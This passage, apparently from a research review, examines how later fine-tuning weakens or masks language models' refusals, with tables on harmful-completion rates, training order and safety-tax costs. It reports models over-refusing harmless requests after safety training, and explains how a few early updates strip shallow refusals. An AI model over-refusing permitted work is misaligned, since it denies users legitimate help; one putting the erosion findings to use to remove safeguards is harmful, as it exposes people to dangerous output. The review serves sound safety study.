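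We can't infer refusal rates from these harm rates, because a model can give a vague, wrong or harmless answer without refusing. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave harmful output for an average of 2.7 per cent of direct requests but explicitly refused only 46.0 per cent. The increase in harm that Qi and colleagues (2023) measured almost certainly includes lost refusals, since the original models gave so few harmful answers, but the number of lost refusals could be larger than the increase.

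### Why a little training can do so much

A refusal may depend mostly on how the answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Suppose a model opens with a refusal to 99 per cent of harmful requests and complies with the rest. If later training lowers that figure to 80 per cent, harmful answers rise from 1 to 20 per cent, even though the model continues after either opening as it did before.

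Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, so the SFT data contains no answers that begin to comply and then stop. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely starts to comply with a harmful request, so the reward rarely penalises the text that would follow a compliant opening.

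Several observations support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1 per cent of the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On a fixed set of harmful answers, its predictions differed from those of its pretrained version mostly over the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harm rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent, even though it had received no safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that standard DPO suppressed unsafe text only weakly between tokens 20 and 100. A staged version of DPO suppressed it 2.7 times as strongly in that range, so the shallowness seems to depend on the training method.

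The account may also explain why harmless data would weaken refusals. Chat models tend to open helpful answers with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many fine-tuning datasets have no such opening. The first updates therefore sharply change how the model begins its answers, and Qi and colleagues (2024) suggest that this disrupts refusal openings as a side effect. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries and on database queries, nearly nine-tenths of the rise in harm came in the first ten of more than 600 updates.

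If abrupt early updates cause the damage, starting with smaller updates should prevent it, and it mostly did. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after ordinary SFT and after the same training with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates.

| Later training data | Before | Ordinary SFT | SFT with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.8 |
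| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The warm-up barely reduced task performance. Many developers already use one, so the losses in the middle column may be larger than those in a well-tuned pipeline. Even under ordinary SFT, the harm rate of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT rose only from 1.8 per cent to between 2.0 and 2.9 per cent. However, Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama, so it isn't clear that Gemma's refusals were sturdier.

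They also tried a loss that protects the opening directly by penalising changes to the first five tokens most heavily. With this loss but no warm-up, the harm rate was 2.0 per cent on database queries and 23.1 per cent on summaries. The penalty has no effect until the model has changed, so it can come too late if the first few updates are large. On harmless data, the warm-up therefore seems to matter at least as much as protecting particular tokens.

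Making refusals deeper also helped. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further on a mix of harmless examples and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests included some that began to comply and then refused. After ordinary SFT on summaries, this model had a harm rate of 2.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the original model. This fits the idea that depth makes refusals last, but some of the benefit could come from the additional safety data, because no comparison model received the same amount of extra training on normal refusals.

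### Training for agent skills

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train chat models on harmless demonstrations of either navigating the web or writing and running code. They then gave the resulting agents harmful tasks and recorded how often each agent refused and how often it completed the task.

| Model | Skill | Refused, before → after (%) | Completed, before → after (%) |
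|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 31.8 → 7.9 | 23.8 → 61.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 3.2 → 4.8 | 27.0 → 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 3.2 → 12.7 | 14.3 → 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 15.2 → 2.6 | 43.4 → 66.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 13.7 → 1.5 | 63.3 → 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 6.0 → 3.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 40.1 → 37.0 | 30.1 → 42.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Code | 19.9 → 3.2 | 50.2 → 77.8 |

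Harmful completions rose in every row, but refusals fell in only six of the eight. Qwen's web agent refused more after training and still completed far more harmful tasks. The share of harmful tasks it neither refused nor completed fell from 83 to 30 per cent, so most of the added completions came from tasks it had previously failed or abandoned. For the Llama web agent, refusals fell by 24 points while completions rose by 38, so lost refusals can't explain the whole rise. Harmful completion rates alone therefore can't show whether an agent has stopped refusing or become more capable.

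The web results are also rather noisy. The percentages are out of 63 tasks, so GLM went from two refusals to three. The code results are more consistent for the open models, but of the two closed models, Gemini lost most of its refusals while GPT-4o-mini lost few. Hahm and colleagues had less control over the closed models, so it is hard to tell why they differed.

All of these agents refused fairly little to begin with, perhaps partly because of the agent software (the instructions and tools around the model). *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* reports cases in which the same model refused far less inside scientific agent software than on its own. Researchers who compared a chat model before training with an agent after training would therefore mistake some of the software's effect for forgetting. Hahm and colleagues avoid this by testing the models as agents both before and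 after training.

### RL for search and reasoning

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve ordinary refusals better. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 chat models to answer factual questions with a search tool. The questions were all harmless, and the reward depended on the answer's correctness and format. Another language model then graded how strongly each model refused harmful requests, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

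On plain requests, each model's average refusal scores before and after RL differed by less than a point. Qwen's scores were 91.8 and 92.5, and Llama's were 96.2 and 97.1. These scores are grades, not the percentage of requests refused. The RL-trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, such as looking up the legal consequences of money laundering instead of how to do it.

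But the refusal score does not capture the whole problem. With web search, the RL-trained Llama still issued harmful queries in 57.1 per cent of cases. Under a stress test, the RL-trained models became considerably less safe than the models they started from. According to Plaut, *SafeSearch* (2025) found that helpfulness training can make search agents less safe even without harmful data. These results are compatible if RL leaves the model refusing plain requests but makes those refusals easier to disrupt.

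*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics and code, in which a program checks the answers. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts and several models, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL but rose by 24.8 points after SFT on worked reasoning.

The average makes RL look a little better than it should, because it includes base models that had not been post-trained as chat assistants and so had no safety training to forget. A large improvement in one mathematics model also helped lower the average. A fairer comparison starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Cho and colleagues tested with both methods. On the largest set, of 1,000 prompts, its harm rate was 9.9 per cent originally, 15.7 after RL, and 27.5 or 50.3 after SFT, depending on the reasoning data. On the four smaller sets,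 RL changed the rate by at most about 2.5 points. RL clearly weakened safety less than SFT here, but it probably did some harm. The training data also differed, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gap.

Cho and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this stability. In the ideal case, RL leaves the average safety of the answers to a prompt unchanged if safety and success at the task are statistically independent. For instance, a mathematics reward would be zero for every answer to a harmful request, so RL would not favour any of them. But this argument leaves out the effects of shared weights, so it can't be used to estimate how much damage RL does indirectly.

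### Lost or masked?

A refusal is lost if later training erased what the model needed to produce it, so that restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it from scratch. It is masked if the model still has most of what it needs to refuse, but something now stops it from doing so. A small change should bring back a masked refusal. Real cases probably fall between the two.

One possible test of whether fine-tuning has masked a model's refusals or removed them is to start its answer with a refusal and see whether the model continues it. When Hahm and colleagues made their fine-tuned Llama agents begin with "I can't", refusals of harmful web tasks rose from 0 to 100 per cent, but refusals of harmful code tasks rose only from 2.6 to 11.1 per cent. (This experiment used a different baseline from the one in the table.) Fine-tuning may therefore have masked the web refusals and removed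 most of the code refusals.

The restored refusals don't yet show that the agent's safety training survived. The pretrained Llama model in Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment had no safety training to recover, but it also became much safer when its answers started with a refusal. Continuing a refusal is an ordinary pattern in written language. The fixed opening also cut the agent's success on harmless web tasks from 22.4 to 10.3 per cent, so it worked partly by making the agent refuse everything. Hahm and colleagues then searched automatically for better openings, which restored many refusals with little loss on harmless tasks. This is stronger evidence because the agent must still be able to tell harmful tasks from harmless ones, although it could have learned that distinction in pretraining.

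Models' internal activations give more direct evidence. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a model would refuse. They applied it throughout the reasoning that models write before answering. In several unsafe models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

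This looks like masking, but the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because its training examples contrasted refusals of harmful requests with normal answers to ordinary conversation. A model can detect harm and still answer the request. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs that a model had detected harm became clearer as its harmful answer went on.

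Yin and colleagues' interventions are more convincing because they changed what the models did. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and produced more refusals. Weakening a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, had the same effects and brought harmful answers below 10 per cent in some models. The models must therefore have had at least some ability to refuse before the interventions. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a compatible explanation, in which these models' reasoning prioritises solving the request over judging whether it is harmful.

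How fast refusals return is another clue. Yin and colleagues restored safety with less than 2 per cent of a safety dataset by choosing the examples where the probe's score dropped most. But in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, training on 500 examples made a model over-refuse, a problem that nearly disappeared with 3,000. Any test of recovery therefore needs to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

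Yin and colleagues also studied finished models and did not follow the same model through a safety stage and a later one. Their results show that a model can have a suppressed ability to refuse, but not that an earlier safety stage put it there. To test that, an experimenter could give one of two copies of a model a safety stage, put both through the same later training, and then count how many safety examples each needed to refuse reliably. If the first copy needed 50 and the second needed 1,000, most of the earlier safety training had survived. If both needed 50, the quick recovery would not show whether it had.

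## Which order loses less, safety first or safety last?

Neither order consistently loses less. Under SFT, one study found that a later capability stage damages safety more than a later safety stage damages capability, which favours training safety last. Under DPO, helpfulness is often easier to damage than safety, and the better order depends on the data and the method.

An order can "lose less" in two senses. The objective trained first may drop less during the second stage, or the finished model may score higher. An order can be better in one sense and worse in the other. Suppose that with safety first, safety falls from 90 to 70 and helpfulness ends at 80. With safety last, helpfulness falls from 80 to 70, and safety reaches only 65 because the helpfulness training made safety harder to learn. Training safety last causes less forgetting, a drop of 10 points instead of 20, but the finished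 model scores lower on both objectives.

### Safety and capability tasks under SFT

Ung and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a base model, so their safety training was its first. They paired each of three capability tasks with each of three safety tasks and trained on every pair in both orders, using 100 steps of SFT per task and three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the number of points the model lost on the first task after training on the second.

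Safety lost more in all nine pairs. The safety tasks lost 0.84 to 46.85 points when a capability task followed, while the capability tasks lost at most 16.87 points when a safety task followed, and in one case gained a point. A drop of 47 points would take a nearly perfect model down to guessing on two-choice questions.

The agreement across all nine pairs is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the pairs reuse the same six tasks. One fragile safety task would affect three of them. The losses also range from 0.84 points, which a developer could ignore, to 46.85, which a developer could not, so knowing that a task concerns safety is little help in predicting how much of it a model will forget.

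SaFeRDialogues, a set of conversations in which one speaker objects to something unsafe and the other responds, also had more training examples than the other five tasks (6,306 versus about 2,240 each). With the same number of steps, the model would have used each SaFeRDialogues example about a third as often. That complicates comparisons with SaFeRDialogues, but it can't explain why the model also lost more performance on the other two safety tasks than on the capability tasks.

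A bigger limitation is that the safety tasks mostly consist of questions about toxicity and social bias, and don't test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. A model could get much worse at recognising insults and still refuse to help with a burglary. The experiment is good evidence that SFT on a new task can damage recently learned judgements about harmful language, but not that it weakens refusals.

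Later training also did more damage to what the model had learned about some demographic groups than about others, which Ung and colleagues call biased forgetting. An overall score can easily hide this. With four groups of equal size, an average loss of 10 points could mean 10 points for each group, or 40 points for one group and none for the other three. Only separate scores for each group would show which had happened.

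Ung and colleagues also compared forgetting with the curvature of the loss, which the bound discussed earlier links to forgetting. Their fit accounted for 85 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$). If curvature is the cause, safety was forgotten more because of how sharp the minima of these particular tasks were. With only six tasks, though, one or two unusually sharp ones could produce much of the fit. Sharp tasks may also share some other property, such as a narrow answer format, that makes them easy to disrupt.

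### Helpfulness and harmlessness under DPO

Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and trained LoRA adapters amounting to about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. Each stage made one pass through its data with $\beta=0.3$. In two of their datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, harmlessness conflicts with helpfulness.

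The table shows accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs per objective after each stage. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and the starting model scores 50 by definition.

| Dataset | Order | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Safety first | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Safety last | 41.1 → 59.7 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety first | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
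| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety last | 73.5 → 95.4 | 67.3 → 57.4 |

On HH-RLHF, performance on whichever objective was trained first declined during the second stage, and helpfulness declined more than harmlessness. The average harmlessness margin fell by 23.6 per cent during the helpfulness stage, from 0.925 to 0.707. The average helpfulness margin fell by 68.8 per cent during the harmlessness stage, from 0.731 to 0.228. The difference was smaller for accuracy, which fell by 5.6 points for harmlessness and 10.7 points for helpfulness.

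Training safety first gives higher final accuracy on both objectives in both datasets. The advantage on HH-RLHF is 1.7 points for harmlessness and 2.4 for helpfulness, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it is 0.5 and 1.3. The harmlessness result is surprising, since one would expect the most recent training to have the most influence.

The HH-RLHF figures suggest that the later stage has to make up for damage done by the earlier one. The helpfulness stage lowered harmlessness from its starting value of 50 per cent to 41.1. The harmlessness stage then added 18.6 points, slightly more than the 17.0 it added to the original model, but nearly half of that gain only reversed the earlier loss, so harmlessness ended at 59.7 per cent. The same thing happened to helpfulness in the other order.

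These differences in final accuracy are too small to be strong evidence for either order. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 60 per cent is about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. The real figure is probably smaller because both models are tested on the same pairs, but with only one random seed, the variation between training runs is unknown. On HH-RLHF, the two orders look close to tied in final accuracy, though the greater forgetting of helpfulness is easier to believe.

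#### Where the losses came from

A model trained on one half of HH-RLHF gets worse on the other, and contradictory labels don't explain why. Bhandari and colleagues found no pairs that appeared in both halves with the preference reversed, and less than 1 per cent of the prompts overlapped. The reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* showed a similar conflict. That paper suggests that reward models trained on both kinds of data may first identify which kind an example is and then score the answer accordingly. Training in stages does little to teach a model this, because each stage contains only one kind.

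The damage to helpfulness was also concentrated in the pairs where the model had most clearly preferred the helpful answer. During the harmlessness stage on HH-RLHF, only 39.3 per cent of helpfulness pairs improved. In the quarter of pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the preferred answer, the gap in average log-probability per token between the two answers shrank by 0.093. For two answers of 100 tokens each, that makes the preferred one about 11,000 times less probable relative to the other. In the quarter where the model had favoured the preferred answer least, the gap hardly changed.

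On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 during the later helpfulness stage, and 71.8 per cent of the harmlessness pairs improved. Many of the dataset's safety pairs contrast a refusal-like answer with a plainly unsafe one, which makes the training signal unusually clear.

Most of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data were benign, and training on them alone raised harmlessness accuracy from 50 to 73.5 per cent, so the helpfulness stage was an easy test of whether earlier safety training persists. When safety training came last, helpfulness accuracy fell by 9.9 points, even though the average helpfulness margin rose.

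Signal strength seems to matter beyond safety. Bhandari and colleagues ran the same experiment with verbosity and coherence, using the HelpSteer2 dataset. Verbosity reached a margin of 4.05 in its own stage and lost 6.7 per cent of it in the next, while coherence reached 0.93 and lost 22.2 per cent. In all three datasets where something degraded, the objective with the larger first-stage margin degraded less. With instruction-following and honesty, which reward similar answers, neither order caused any loss on average.

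#### Do the objectives pull against each other?

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether forgetting came from direct conflict between the objectives. During the second stage, they measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the current and earlier objectives. A value of −1 would mean that each update undid the earlier training. The average was between −0.007 and +0.028 across all eight runs, so the gradients were almost at right angles. They conclude that indirect drift or an imbalance of signal strength is a more likely cause, but they call the evidence suggestive.

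However, noise in the gradients could produce the same result. They computed the earlier objective's gradient on one fixed batch, and a gradient from a few examples is mostly specific to those examples. Suppose the two objectives' true average gradients conflicted, with a cosine of −0.3, but made up only 15 per cent of the length of each batch's gradient. If the rest were unrelated noise, the measured cosine would be about $-0.3\times0.15\times0.15$, or −0.007.

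A second measurement compared the adapters themselves. The second stage moved the adapter weights by about 9 per cent of their length in the safety datasets, at nearly a right angle to where they already pointed. This probably says very little about the training. LoRA adapters come in pairs of matrices, one of which normally starts with random values. For the adapter size used here, the usual random values alone have a length of

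$$\sqrt{7\times 32\times \tfrac{32}{3}}\approx 48.9,$$

where the factors are seven adapted matrices per layer, 32 layers, and an adapter rank of 32 divided by three. The lengths that Bhandari and colleagues report after the first stage are between 48.8 and 49.4. So they were measuring the second stage's movement almost entirely against the random starting point, and nearly any movement would be at right angles to that.

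### A method that reverses the better order

Scores on generated answers give a third result. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* compares both orders, using SafeRLHF for harmlessness and UltraFeedback for helpfulness. It tests ordinary DPO and a new method called MORA, which changes the safety data.

MORA rests on the idea that a purely harmful prompt gives the model no chance to be both safe and helpful. It builds better prompts in four steps:

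1. find harmful prompts on which the model's answers score poorly for helpfulness;
2. have a language model merge each one with a harmless request, in four different wordings;
3. sample eight answers to each wording and discard wordings where all eight are safe or all eight are unsafe;
4. keep the wording with the widest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers as the DPO pair.

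A merged prompt might ask for help balancing a chemical equation and also for bomb-making instructions. A good answer balances the equation and refuses to give the instructions. Training on 5,856 such prompts instead of the purely harmful ones therefore teaches the model some helpfulness during the safety stage.

*OrthAlign* (2025) addresses the same problem by confining the weight updates for different objectives to directions that shouldn't interfere with one another. The table includes its results for both orders. "Harmless" is the share of harmless answers to harmful requests, and "helpful" is a win rate on which the starting model scores 50.

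| Method | Order | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| DPO | Safety only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO | Helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| DPO | Safety first | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| DPO | Safety last | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |
| OrthAlign | Safety first | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| OrthAlign | Safety last | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |
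| MORA | Safety first | 99.26 | 73.23 | 86.25 |
| MORA | Safety last | 99.79 | 64.38 | 82.09 |

Safety last has the better average by 4.3 points with ordinary DPO, the baseline, but safety first is better by 4.2 points with MORA. Citing only the MORA result as evidence for safety first would omit the opposite result for the baseline in the same table.

The two columns before the average show the reason for the reversal. Under all three methods, helpfulness is about 9 or 10 points higher when it comes last, but the loss in harmlessness depends on the method. Under ordinary DPO, a later helpfulness stage cuts the harmless rate from 90.38 to 56.53 per cent, leaving it 18.5 points below the safety-last model. Under MORA, the two orders differ by only half a point on harmlessness.

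With ordinary DPO, training safety last scores 18.5 points higher on harmlessness and 9.9 points lower on helpfulness than training it first. A developer who valued a point of helpfulness at more than about 1.9 points of harmlessness would therefore choose safety first.

The MORA paper describes its method as robust to training order because the averages remain comparable. Harmlessness is stable, but helpfulness differs by nine points, so that description is generous. The comparison also gives single figures without error ranges. OrthAlign doesn't independently confirm the result for ordinary DPO, since its baseline scores match those in the MORA comparison.

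### Why the studies disagree

It helps to put the DPO results on one scale. Plaut defines the persistence of an objective as

$$\frac{\text{score after both stages}-\text{score after the other objective alone}}{\text{score after this objective alone}-\text{score after the other objective alone}},$$

where the objective in question came first. A value of 0 means that the second stage wiped out the first, and 1 means that it did no damage. Applying this to the accuracies and rates above gives the following.

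| Experiment | Persistence of safety | Persistence of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.01 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary DPO in the MORA comparison | 0.35 | 0.64 |

In Plaut's own agent experiments, the averages were 0.84 for safety and about 0.1 or less for helpfulness. DPO therefore doesn't reliably protect safety, though three of these four results might suggest that it does.

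The experiments in the last two rows of the table are the most useful to compare. Both used DPO with LoRA on Llama 3 models of similar size, with safety data from the SafeRLHF family, but one model kept all of its safety gains and the other lost about two-thirds of them.

The later helpfulness data probably explain part of this. The helpfulness pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF made the model more harmless, whereas UltraFeedback, when used alone, lowered the harmless rate from 46.73 to 38.46 per cent. The second stage in the MORA comparison also used three passes through the data instead of one and twice the peak learning rate. Forgetting tends to grow with how far the weights move, so this heavier training alone could make safety less durable.

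The scoring method may matter just as much. Bhandari and colleagues compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, while the MORA comparison scored answers that the models wrote. Scoring fixed pairs can miss a lost refusal, especially when the margin is large. With $\beta=0.3$, a margin of 14.07 means that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's had typically grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$. For harmlessness on HH-RLHF, the factor is about 22. After a shift of $10^{20}$, later training could make the refusal far less probable and the pair would still count as correct. The model might also write a harmful answer worded differently from the rejected one, which the test would not detect.

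The starting models also differed. Bhandari and colleagues used a model that Meta had already trained for safety, while the MORA comparison started from one that gave harmless answers to fewer than half of the harmful requests. Existing safety training might make the effects of a new safety stage easier to retain, because the stage would mostly strengthen behavior the model already has. None of these experiments tests this directly, but running the same two stages from both models would be a straightforward way to do so.

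The result of Ung and colleagues is harder to explain because their experiment differs from the DPO studies in nearly every respect. SFT has no KL penalty, which could explain large losses, but this applies equally to capability and safety, so it doesn't explain why safety declined more.

Task format is a more likely explanation for the asymmetry. When a task expects a short answer in a fixed form, a model can lose many points by picking up the next task's way of answering, even if its judgement has barely changed. If the safety tasks had more fragile formats, they would appear to suffer more. Safety could also be at a disadvantage here because of a weak training signal, since a hundred steps on a base model may leave a much weaker preference than thousands of pairs contrasting refusals with plainly unsafe answers.

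Rerunning the toxicity and bias tasks under DPO from the same base model could show whether safety loses more because of the algorithm or because of the tasks. The tasks can be converted, since any question with a right and a wrong answer can become a DPO preference pair. The tasks would be responsible if safety still lost more in every pairing of tasks, and the algorithm would be responsible if the asymmetry vanished or reversed.

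For now, the most sensible rule is probably to train first whichever objective better survives later training. This fits the SFT results, where capability held up better, and it picks the order with the higher average in the MORA comparison, both for ordinary DPO and for MORA itself. The rule is partly circular, since an objective that survives the second stage will have a good final score. But developers can measure how well each objective survives without full training runs, by trying both orders on a small share of the data and testing the resulting models' answers.

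## What does a safety stage at the end cost?

A safety stage at the end can leave a model's reasoning accuracy almost unchanged, or it can cut it by two-thirds. Much of that range comes from the safety examples and the training settings, so a large loss doesn't by itself show that safety training shouldn't come last. A late safety stage also tends to cause over-refusal, which some of the studies don't measure.

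The case for training safety last is that no later stage can erase it, and that it can repair damage from earlier stages. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of test questions before training for reasoning and to 60.4 per cent after it. A safety stage before the reasoning stage would have been exposed to the same damage.

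However, the protection lasts only until someone trains the model again. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, alternated between training LLaMA-7B on data that included biased examples and safety training on unbiased ones. Each safety session removed the bias, but it returned as soon as training on the biased data resumed, and it grew worse over many rounds. A developer who releases a model's weights can't guarantee that safety training will be the last training the model receives.

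### The tax on reasoning

Huang and colleagues added a final safety stage to the training of three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The stage consisted of five passes of SFT over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's examples contain long reasoning about the request. The table shows the share of 1,000 test questions that got harmful answers and the models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

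| Model | Safety data | Harmful answers, before → after (%) | GPQA accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 60.4 → 0.8 | 58.6 → 35.4 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 50.7 → 6.3 | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 50.7 → 42.1 | 55.6 → 54.5 |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 29.5 → 1.2 | 49.5 → 34.8 |
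| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 29.5 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 41.4 |

All three models started from the same Qwen model, which scored 40.4 per cent on GPQA before reasoning training, so DirectRefusal erased each model's entire gain on GPQA from that training. For s1.1-32B, the average over GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent with DirectRefusal and to 56.3 with SafeChain. During DirectRefusal training, the model is shown thousands of times that thinking stops after one sentence, and it could easily carry that habit over to mathematics.

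LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy after safety training with SafeChain and became no safer. That doesn't fit Huang and colleagues' description of the results as a seemingly unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning.

### Safety examples that contain reasoning

Better examples can make the loss much smaller. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with about 41,000 harmful requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each one using the relevant safety policy. GPT-4o graded the results, and the team kept 1,000 varied examples from those with full marks. Across five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SFT on these examples on average improved safety by 40 per cent and lowered reasoning performance by 1.1 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers rose from 45.4 to 93.3 per cent, while its reasoning score fell from 60.4 to 57.4 per cent.

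Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss with the same dataset. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, they trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, and its average reasoning accuracy fell by 17 points. Their learning rate was five times as high as that of Wang and colleagues, and their starting model and tests also differed. The small loss that Wang and colleagues report therefore depends on more than their dataset.

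Xie and colleagues suspected that safety examples do harm when their style differs from the model's own writing. They had s1.1-7B restate each example in its own words, kept the original wherever the new version rambled or merely commented on the task, and trained the model as before. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on reasoning and 38.3 per cent on safety. The examples in R1-Act, the third dataset in the table, use fixed steps to judge a request's harmfulness.

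| Safety data | Reasoning, original → rewritten examples (%) | Safety, original → rewritten examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 → 48.7 | 99.5 → 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 → 44.1 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| R1-Act | 21.1 → 42.3 | 98.4 → 98.4 |

Rewriting helped a lot with two datasets, though it still left the model 9 to 16 points below where it started. Rewriting DirectRefusal probably also replaces its one repeated thought with many different ones, so familiar wording may not be the only reason rewriting helped.

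Safety training may have reduced reasoning ability less than the scores suggest. After training on the original R1-Act examples, the model scored 4.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing among ten options would score about 10 per cent. Many of its answers must therefore have been missing or unusable, perhaps because they ran past the 5,000-token limit.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own safety examples. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and should be refused, collect its reasoning and refusal, and discard any response that a separate safety classifier rejects. They then use LoRA to train the model on the remaining responses, with the hint removed from the prompts. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 52.7 to 28.7 per cent, while average reasoning accuracy fell only from 64.9 to 64.4.

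One of their baselines, DirectRefusal, lowered Qwen3-4B's score by only 0.2 points with LoRA, although it had lowered s1.1-32B's by 31 points under full fine-tuning. Another, STAR-1, did not lower Qwen3-4B's score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, which seems too strong.

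Huang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to RL. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, provide some evidence that they do, although the losses were smaller. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for safety with two standard RL algorithms and a simple safe-or-unsafe reward. Its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 per cent to 62.1 with one algorithm and 61.8 with the other, about the same as after SFT on STAR-1 (61.5). With their own RL method, which adds reasoning problems to the safety stage and adjusts conflicting updates, the average fell only to 64.8. But accuracy on one of the two coding tests still fell from 39.8 to 33.7 per cent, so the method did not eliminate the loss, although the paper claims it did.

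### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep its reasoning scores and still become much less useful. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DirectRefusal barely changed Qwen3-4B's reasoning scores, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8 to 32 per cent. Harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of dangerous requests, fell by only five points. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.2 to 83.6 per cent.

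Sun, Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The middle column shows the average result across three sets of harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones.

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
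| R1-Act | 49.0 | 78.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3 | 96.0 |

Safer models generally refuse more harmless requests, but the increase for a given gain in safety varies widely. R1-Act was less safe than STAR-1 and also refused more harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts to SAVeR² more than halved over-refusal but lowered safety by three points. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that SafeChain rarely refuses harmless requests but offers little protection, whereas a method called R2D refuses far more requests, both harmful and harmless.

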